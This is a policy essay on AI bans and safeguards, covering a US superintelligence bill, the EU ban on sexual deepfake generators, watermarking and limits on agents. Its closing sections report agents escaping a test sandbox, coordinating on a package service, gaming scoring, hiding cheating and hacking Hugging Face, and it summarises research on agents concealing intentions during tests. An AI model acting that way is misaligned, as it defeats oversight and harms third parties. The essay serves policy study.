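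Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, defines superintelligence differently, by a list of abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. These abilities resemble what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which a separate part of the bill covers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

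Casar described this part as a ban on systems that show the precursors, while Stan describes the ability to self-modify only as a warning sign. A warning sign would lead officials to examine a system, whereas a ban would make it illegal. The sponsors' summaries suggest an approach in between, in which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A company could then keep a model that had a dangerous capability if it removed that capability. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

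Removing an ability is harder when it is part of a useful skill. A model that can find security holes for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers to use. Officials would have to decide whether the developer must remove the skill itself, which would make the model less useful to defenders, or only train the model not to misuse it. To prevent a model from subverting shutdown, the developer would mainly have to change what the model tends to do with its skills, because a model that writes good code probably has the technical skill to copy itself to another machine.

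The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a figure Stan takes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The European Union's threshold for systemic risk is about the same. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 405B is above it, so the pause would stop companies from training many models well behind today's best. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors describe the measure as a pause on development, which suggests that companies could keep selling finished models.

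The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, even if no one had found the systems to be safe. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing lenient rules. The 2025 statement's test of scientific consensus would be harder to manipulate, but people would disagree about whether scientists had reached consensus.

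After the pause, a company would need a charter, or licence, from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. Charters would cover only systems below the level of superintelligence, which would stay illegal.

People who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

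The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both versions were in committee in November 2026, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Some employees of AI companies support it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in.

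### Would the ban cover GPT-6 Astra?

On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. The first definition would be hard to apply to a model like Astra, which is far better than most people at some tasks but whose performance on others depends on how examiners run the test.

Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Almost nobody could match that across the whole set. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests models in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9 per cent with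 software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

OpenAI presented the higher score as a sign that Astra had exhausted the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, also disputed the AGI label.

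The bill's definition does not mention AGI, so a court would not have to settle that argument, but it would have to decide which people to compare Astra with. Astra probably knows more law, medicine and chemistry than a randomly chosen adult, but a specialist in each field is a much higher standard. The court would also need a list of domains. A language model does well if mathematics, programming and translation count as three domains and all office work counts as one, but it does worse if each occupation counts separately. Even then, there would be room for dispute because test scores are only weakly linked to real work.

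Prosecutors would find it hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Astra exceeds people in most domains. Under the broader wording of 3 September, they would only have had to prove that it matches people across a broad range of domains. They could also have relied on the 99.9 per cent score, since changing the software around a model is an easy modification. The permanent ban might then have covered a product already on sale.

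A criminal law should define what it forbids more precisely than this. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to tell what they forbid, and Landes notes that the definition would have to survive constitutional scrutiny. The department could reduce the vagueness by specifying the tests, the human comparison group and the score that counts as exceeding that group. But a developer could then train its model to finish just below that score, or hold back the software that brings out the model's best performance.

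The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, has a narrower definition, which according to Congress Docket includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. It would exclude a system that answers questions very well but cannot pursue a goal for long, although a company could still turn such a system into an agent by adding tools and memory.

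### Defining a ban by its outcome

Some lawyers raise a more basic objection to the second definition, a system able to destroy or disempower humanity. They argue that nobody can apply a ban that defines a system by the outcome it could cause until that outcome has occurred. Before then, a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could do something no system has ever done. If the outcome did occur, the courts might no longer exist. A company's lawyers would advise that its next model did not meet the definition, and nobody could prove them wrong.

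Supporters of a ban reply that the law can forbid measurable precursors to a catastrophe. Governments act against illegal nuclear weapons programmes before any bomb explodes, and they control enriched uranium and plutonium because a bomb requires one or the other. A rule on AI could likewise forbid training with more than a certain amount of compute, or forbid models with an ability that examiners can test for, without requiring anyone to prove that a particular model would cause a catastrophe.

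Banning a precursor works only if it is closely tied to the danger. The federal assault weapons ban, in force from 1994 to 2004, named particular guns, listed physical features and limited new magazines to ten rounds, so gun makers knew what it forbade. But many powerful hunting rifles lacked the listed features and remained legal, which made the ban underinclusive, in LawAI's terms. Nuclear controls have less of this problem because the material they restrict has no substitute.

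Training compute would be a good precursor to restrict if superintelligence could come only from enormous training runs. Nobody knows whether this is true, so a compute limit might delay superintelligence for a long time or only briefly.

The precursors that Roll Call lists vary in quality. Helping to design biological weapons is dangerous in itself, so a rule against it would be justified even if it had nothing to do with superintelligence. Deception is far too broad as it stands, since a model that bluffs well at poker or writes a convincing villain can deceive humans. Officials would need to distinguish deception that a user asks for from a system's attempts to mislead the people responsible for it.

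The second kind of deception has already happened. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got out of a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. An official could therefore apply a precursor rule to existing systems without deciding whether any of them is superintelligent. The official might find that several leading models already break the rule, which helps explain why the sponsors speak of removing capabilities as well as banning models.

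The bill also partly answers the lawyers by punishing attempts. A person can be guilty of attempting a crime they never completed if they intended it and took real steps towards it. A company that announces superintelligence as its goal and starts a training run to reach it would itself supply much of the evidence. It would be harder to convict if it called the same run an improvement to its office software, so companies would quickly learn to avoid the word "superintelligence".

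It would therefore make sense for the law to state the outcome as its purpose and attach criminal penalties to the precursors. The department could add a precursor when researchers discover another route to the same danger, and developers would know in advance what could send them to prison.

### Bans on narrower properties

Several proposals target one dangerous property instead of a general level of intelligence. The most prominent of these properties is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs a more capable system, which then does the same. The concern is that progress could become too fast for people to check each step. Crowell & Moring report that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, has published a framework that would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. It would also create an independent safety agency and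 require companies to report breaches.

Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled technical safeguards would face criminal penalties. The bill would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations. Because this offence is defined entirely by its outcome, it could be used to punish people after a disaster but would do little to help officials stop a project beforehand.

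Casar told reporters that his own bill also targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". The scope of a ban could depend on that phrase. Suppose a model writes nearly all the code for its successor and runs most of the experiments, while a few researchers choose the goals and approve the final training run. That still involves human input, even if the researchers understand little of what they approve. If the law instead covered any use of AI in designing better AI, it would forbid a programmer at a laboratory from accepting a model's correction to one line of training code.

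Legislators can ban self-improvement itself or ban models capable of it, and the choice affects enforcement. A ban on the activity is an operating restriction. It allows a developer to have a capable model but not to use it for self-improvement, and inspectors can examine records of who proposed, wrote and approved each change. Khanna's ban is on models *capable* of self-improvement, which makes it a design restriction. Testing for the ability is harder, because the most convincing demonstration would be a model producing a better successor, which the law is meant to prevent.

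*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) takes this difficulty with testing further. It concerns *long-term planning agents*, which choose their actions by working out the effects far into the future. If a developer builds such an agent to collect as much reward as possible, but can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to take control of the reward away from people and to hide this intention until it can succeed.

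Cohen and colleagues argued that safety tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it ends. Giving the agent a real chance to escape control would make the test more realistic but also dangerous. They concluded that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

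Their argument supports a ban on precursors but is a reason not to define those precursors by tested abilities. If a system can hide what it would do, a good test result offers little reassurance, and regulators have to rely on things the system cannot fake, such as its training method and computing power. The argument's weight depends on how closely real systems resemble the agent it describes. Developers train current language models partly on human text and partly with rewards, so it is unclear whether the models plan for reward over long periods. The July incident shows that such systems can conceal misconduct from their supervisors, but not that they have a lasting plan to take control.

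The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which a group of scientists and public figures launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its examples included control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without human permission. A rule against self-copying limits what developers may build, whereas a rule on nuclear weapons limits how governments may use a system that might be harmless elsewhere. Governments can agree to such rules one at a time, which is an advantage over a ban that depends on a single definition of superintelligence, but a list of rules can miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

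| Proposal | What it would forbid | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Public appeal |
| Cohen and colleagues (2024) | Building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Academic proposal |
| Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Behaviours and uses that governments would agree on | Public appeal |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Developing superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it | Public appeal |
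| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Superintelligence permanently, and development at 10^25 operations or more until rules exist | Bill, in committee |
| El-Sayed framework (2026) | Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement | Policy framework |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Planned bill |

### Lost benefits and foreign competitors

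Opponents of a ban point to the benefits society would give up. Trump told the United Nations that he would not stifle something that will be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Casar also spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but answered the objection by saying that the bill leaves most systems alone.

His answer works well for specialised tools. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins would usually need far less than 10^25 operations, and hospitals could keep using existing models. It works less well for research that depends on the next generation of general-purpose models. A pause would delay any cures that came from those models, and some patients would die in the meantime. Under the permanent ban, benefits that only superintelligence could provide would never arrive unless Congress repealed the law.

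Supporters think that developing superintelligence risks a much greater loss. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This is a good reason to wait while nobody knows how to control such a system, because people can still get the benefits later but cannot undo an extinction. It is a weaker reason for a ban with no condition for ending it. The 2025 statement fits the argument better, because it would let development resume if scientists solved the problem of control.

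Landes reports another objection, that a pause without an international agreement could let America's rivals gain ground without reducing the danger. Executives have also made their support conditional on other countries taking part. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and in February Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

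According to Roll Call, Casar replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair criticism of leaving safety to the companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and argues that none had taken meaningful steps to honour this. But Casar's reply does not answer the objection about foreign rivals, who are real even if the companies cannot be trusted.

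Under the bill, the new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the United States would use export controls to hold back development elsewhere. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares this with the arms agreements of the Cold War. However, the sponsors' summaries do not describe the American pause as depending on such an agreement, so American companies would stop first.

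The effect of a pause on American companies' lead over China depends on how long the pause lasts and how large the lead is. Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". If the lead were a year and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month pause would erase half of it and a two-year pause would erase all of it. Chinese developers might slow down, since some of them learn from the outputs of American models. But the bill sets no maximum length for the pause, and creating a federal department can easily take more than a year.

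The objection also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September. If its owner can control the system, coming second could be a disaster for the United States. If nobody can control it, an American system would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and both governments would have a reason to stop, though each would still want proof that the other had stopped. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who declined to endorse the ban, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping.

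## Requiring safeguards in the design

Legislators can also let companies build a capability but forbid them to sell it without certain protections. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has applied such a rule to AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The rule bans apps made to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude, and in effect requires general image generators to have safeguards. Press reports usually call it a ban on "nudification" apps.

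### The Grok episode

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok, which is available on the social network X. Within days, users were making realistic sexualised images of real women and girls, some of them minors. According to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026), researchers at the Paris non-profit AI Forensics estimated that the tool generated at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January. A spokesperson for the European Commission called the content "appalling" and "clearly illegal".

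Until then, European law had contained few rules on the tool itself. Euronews (2026) reports that the Union had treated such images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) object in *Targeted and Ignored* that this approach works only after the harm is done and relies on victims to find and report the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight women were online at the time. For 22 members, the researchers found pages with a link to a generating tool next to the member's biography or portrait.

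According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, at first thought existing laws were enough to secure a degree of compliance. She was thinking mainly of the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms. Members of Parliament wanted to go further. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped design the ban, told Entrevue in *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he had wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. Parliament and the Council agreed on the ban in May 2026. By December, according to the Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, Virkkunen was defending it by arguing that removing content afterwards or disclosing its origin was far from sufficient.

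### The test for providers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. National law may still allow police to generate such material in an investigation, or testers to check whether a system complies.

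A provider breaks either prohibition by putting a system on the market, or into service, if one of these conditions holds:

1. Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the provider designed and trained the system, without significant technical modification by the user, *and* the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

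An app sold for undressing people meets the first condition even if its provider adds a filter that blocks a few celebrities. Under the second condition, an authority has to show that the material was foreseeable and that the safeguards were inadequate, so a general image generator can be lawful despite being able to produce the material. The regulation's introductory recitals expressly leave providers free to develop the technical capability. "This is not a strict prohibition," Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

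A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so generating it by accident is not a violation. The AI Act also exempts private individuals from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law still largely governs their conduct, as the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) points out. The Act can therefore do little about a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph, and it depends on the safeguards the provider has built into the tool.

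The prohibition on intimate images does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or realistic pictures that are only partly nude and reveal no intimate parts. According to Soares, AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie had recently put the subject back in the news. The ban would probably not cover those images. It also would not cover AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs, an example raised by the researcher Silvia Semenzin, although some of the women would experience them as a serious violation. A broader definition would protect more people but make the filters harder to build, because a picture of someone in swimwear can be an insult or an ordinary advertisement.

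On the day the two prohibitions began to apply, the Commission published draft guidelines on them. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that the Commission will accept comments until 8 January 2027. Its existing guidelines on prohibited practices, from February 2025, do not cover these cases. For now, the recitals are the main guide to what counts as an adequate safeguard, and they do not specify an acceptable failure rate.

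### A general image generator, step by step

Suppose a company offers an image generator through its website. Users can type a description, or upload a photograph and ask for changes. The model runs on the company's own servers.

The company did not build the tool to undress people, so the intended-purpose condition is probably not met, but its advertising could change this. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission says in draft guidelines on another part of the AI Act that excluding a use in the terms of use is not enough if the product's marketing promotes it. If authorities reason the same way here, a company that fills its advertisements with "before and after" pictures would find it hard to argue that its tool is general.

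The next question is whether prohibited images are foreseeable and reproducible. After Grok, any provider of a photo-editing tool would find it hard to claim that they were unforeseeable. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain twice. Rewording a request is not a significant technical modification, so if the provider's testers can get prohibited images by trying different wordings, the provider has to rely on its safeguards, and the recitals list several kinds.

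*Data cleaning* means removing harmful material from the training data. It comes before all the other safeguards, and users cannot switch it off. However, image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on adult nudes and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce abuse material that its training data never contained. A company could remove all nudity, but this would make the model somewhat less useful to medical illustrators and artists. It would then have to retrain the model, and a company with a product already on sale had only about four months between the regulation's entry into force and the start of the ban.

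*Refusal training* teaches the model to decline certain requests. It works well when a user asks for a picture plainly, but less well when the user describes the same picture indirectly, for example as a study for a painting. The company can also separately check each request before it reaches the model, but this has a similar weakness. Citing an October 2026 report by the technology site Ars Technica, Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of a person, but that users can get round these blocks.

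*Output filters* check the finished image before the user sees it, so the wording of the prompt matters less. They still miss some prohibited images and block some lawful ones. Suppose a generator makes a million images a day, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and the filter catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Each day, 10 prohibited images get through and 9,990 lawful ones are blocked. Making the filter stricter will block more lawful images, while loosening it will let through more prohibited ones and harm more victims.

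A filter also cannot detect consent, because two identical pictures may differ only in whether the person depicted agreed to them. A general service will probably block all realistic nudity in edits of uploaded photographs, because checking consent for each one would be expensive. A service intended for consensual nude images cannot do this, and under the recitals it should collect and demonstrate the consent of the people depicted.

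*Abuse detection* looks for patterns across many requests. If each attempt to get past the other safeguards has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, a user's chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

For ten attempts this is about 5 per cent, and for 200 attempts 63 per cent. Suspending an account after ten blocked requests therefore makes a large difference, unless the user can open a new account with just another e-mail address. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, a wording that works once often works again, and users share it, so the company also needs a way to receive reports and correct the flaw quickly. The regulation makes such correction part of the test.

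*Contract terms* can forbid users to make prohibited images. The recitals mention usage restrictions as only one measure among several, and William Fry infers that a provider relying on terms alone would find it hard to show that its safeguards are adequate. The wording of the article supports this, since it refers to *technical* safety measures that "reliably prevent" the outcome. A contract term does not stop the software from producing an image, and it is unlikely to deter people who intend to humiliate someone. Terms still give the provider a legal basis for suspending accounts.

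The same measures do less for an open-weight model, which runs on other people's machines. The effects of data cleaning and refusal training are in the weights, so every copy includes them. But the provider cannot watch for abuse on a stranger's computer, and a user can delete an output filter that comes as separate software. The recitals allow for this by calling only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, strongly supports the ban. But according to Köver, the group also warns against making the developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. Köver adds that under the new rules, anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is liable for the modified system.

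Grok's editing feature, as it stood in January 2026, would have had little chance of passing this test. Ordinary users obtained large numbers of the images within days, without modifying anything, despite whatever safeguards xAI had. It is less clear whether the leading generators would pass. The October report indicates that users can get past their safeguards, but a successful workaround does not show how often ordinary attempts fail, and under the law, how likely users are to succeed matters as much as whether they can.

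### Marking what a system produces

Article 50 of the AI Act requires a much milder safeguard. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must give the output a mark that software can read, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date, and since 2 December to older ones. It does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user puts in. A mark does not help the victim of a sexual image, who suffers even if software can identify the picture as fake. It is more useful against forged news photographs and cloned voices, because their harm depends on people believing them.

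The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The two main ways a provider can mark an image are to attach a note to the file saying how it was made and to hide a faint pattern, called a *watermark*, in the pixels. A screenshot doesn't keep the note, and many programs drop it when they convert a file. A good watermark can survive a screenshot and moderate compression, but heavy cropping may weaken it, and someone can remove it by having another model redraw the picture.

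Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels in which to hide anything. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and makes the model slightly prefer words from one half. Ordinary text contains about 50 per cent preferred words. Suppose that marked text contains 65 per cent:

| Text | Expected preferred words | Chance that ordinary text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 130 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
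| 200 words, half of them replaced | 115 | About 1 in 50 |
| 20 words, unedited | 13 | About 1 in 8 |

A university that treated 115 preferred words as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse about 20 of every 1,000 honest students. A stricter limit would protect these students but miss most of the edited essays. The numbers vary with the method and the strength of the preference. A stronger preference makes the mark easier to detect but worsens the writing.

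The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, published in final form in June 2026, exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens from watermarking. The exemption is sensible because a short text contains little evidence of a watermark. But the Code is voluntary, and the law firm William Fry notes that Article 50 of the AI Act has no exception for short texts. A provider that does not sign the Code would need another way to show that it complies with Article 50.

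If software finds a mark in a picture, the picture is probably artificial. A picture in which it finds no mark may be a real photograph, an artificial picture whose mark someone removed, or the work of a model that never added one. The last possibility would remain even if marks survived all editing, so newspapers and courts should not treat an unmarked picture as authentic.

### Limits built into agents

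Filters examine what a system produces. An agent also acts, for example by sending e-mails, moving money or changing records, and the harm may be done before anybody examines the result. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish *goal autonomy* from *solution autonomy*. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, so the user may approve of the goal but object to the method.

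Data protection law already holds organisations responsible for how they process personal data. Under the Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must achieve the required results and be able to demonstrate that it has. Reed and colleagues argue that a controller that lets an agent choose how to use the data has itself made a decision about how to use it, and so cannot blame the agent.

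Authorities have taken this position in several cases. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, partly because its answers included personal data without a legitimate basis. Neither case involved a modern agent, but the reasoning applies more strongly to agents because they do more without asking for approval.

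A controller that is responsible for everything an agent does, but cannot predict what it will do, has a strong reason to limit what the agent is able to do. For example, a clinic that uses an agent to book appointments could give it access to the whole computer system and instruct it not to open medical files, or give it an account that reaches only the calendar. The instruction protects the files only if the agent interprets it correctly every time, even when a patient's e-mail contains text designed to mislead it, whereas the restricted account keeps them closed regardless of the agent's interpretation. Restricting the account also suits the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it has specified.

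Other technical limits work the same way. The clinic could cap what the agent may spend, allow it to contact only approved services, or require staff to confirm any irreversible action. A way to shut the agent down is a further backstop. The developer can provide the permission controls, but the clinic has to set them.

These limits make agents less useful, since an agent that must ask before every step saves little time. They can also fail. Permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential files and send e-mails can leak the files. Reed and colleagues also warn that training with rewards may lead agents to evade monitoring and guardrails that get in the way of a goal. The July attack on Hugging Face began with an escape of this kind, but it involved unusually capable agents in a test of hacking skills. It is therefore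 weak evidence about how a booking agent would behave, though it is a good reason not to rely on a single barrier for the most capable systems.

### Adequate results or prescribed techniques

A rule on safeguards can require a result and let the provider choose the means, or it can prescribe the means. The ban on intimate images mostly requires a result. Its recitals list techniques only as examples, and measures are adequate under them if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

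Standards of this kind keep up with technology. If a filter that was excellent in 2026 is poor by 2029, the provider will have to replace it, even if the law hasn't changed. Prescribed techniques are easier to check. An inspector can see in an afternoon whether a company has an output filter, and a small company knows what to buy. But a company can install every item on a list and still have a product that makes fake nude images of real people, and it would then have a good defence. Reed and colleagues criticise the AI Act's detailed governance rules on these grounds, arguing that compliance tends to become a matter of ticking boxes.

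They also find that regulators enforce standards based on results less strictly than the wording suggests. Regulators publish guidance and then treat firms that followed it leniently. Regulators also find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, since no system of governance could have prevented every failure. In practice, the standards are closer to a duty of *due diligence*, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

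The ban's article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. If authorities read the article strictly, perhaps no capable image generator could stay on the market, because determined users can get past even the best current safeguards. If they accept whatever the leading companies do as the state of the art, the industry sets its own standard. The final guidelines will need to set a standard between these two.

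Rules could specify how to measure whether a safeguard works. An authority might have testers make a fixed number of attempts to defeat it, using methods that real users are known to try. If all *n* independent attempts fail, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts, the rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts. Software could make the attempts, but people would have to check the results. Such a test would not reveal a trick that nobody had thought of, so the provider would still need a duty to correct reported misuse.

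Measurement would also help with an incentive problem that Reed and colleagues describe. Careful monitoring creates evidence that regulators can use against a company, so a company can benefit from monitoring little and plausibly claiming ignorance. The ban reduces this advantage because it also covers misuse that others report and foreseeable misuse that the company never observed. If authorities ran their own tests, the advantage would shrink further.

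For most safeguards, the best arrangement is probably to make the result binding and add a short list of minimum measures that officials can update. The marking rules come close to this: Article 50 sets the result, the voluntary Code describes techniques, and the Commission and the Union's AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply. Providers may use other methods but must prove that they work. There is a stronger case for prescribing one technique, restricted access, for agents that handle sensitive data. An inspector can verify what an agent's account can reach without predicting what the agent will do, and the restriction does not go out of date when the model improves.

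## Restricting training, testing and internal use

The safeguards in a finished product offer no protection while the developer is still training and testing the underlying model. Developers deliberately turn some of them off during this period, because they cannot measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The model may already be working as an agent, with programs to run and some kind of network connection, so it can damage other people's systems before release. Thieves can also steal its weights. Rules for this period therefore deal mostly with the controls around the model, such as the test environment, tools, monitoring and security for the weights, and with the conditions for continuing training.

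### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It kept the AI agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments without direct internet access, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents could download software from an internal package service. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and the prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

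The trouble had started two months earlier, during ordinary training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not reach. It tried and failed to get out through the package service. Four days later another agent, which lacked a file about proteins, left a note on the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had got online, partly by using information from the board, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

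On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the package service down, and OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator rights over it. The company closed the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, although the managers responsible for incidents did not yet know about the message board. The next day agents began to escape again through a different flaw.

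For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to make the scoring program pass them anyway. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. In the attack, agents used login details that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, ran their own code on Hugging Face's live servers, and copied four private code repositories.

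Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's systems led OpenAI's investigators to files containing Hugging Face login details. The two companies shared information on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

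OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and locked away the weights, but they later found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. A rule requiring a developer to stop a model is of limited use if the developer does not know everywhere it is running.

METR's evidence is strong on how the agents behaved but does not cover how the company reacted. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own inquiry and planned repairs. It could also redact non-public information, although METR wrote that it had mentioned any redactions important to its conclusions. The account of what staff noticed in May and did on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises that account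 as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

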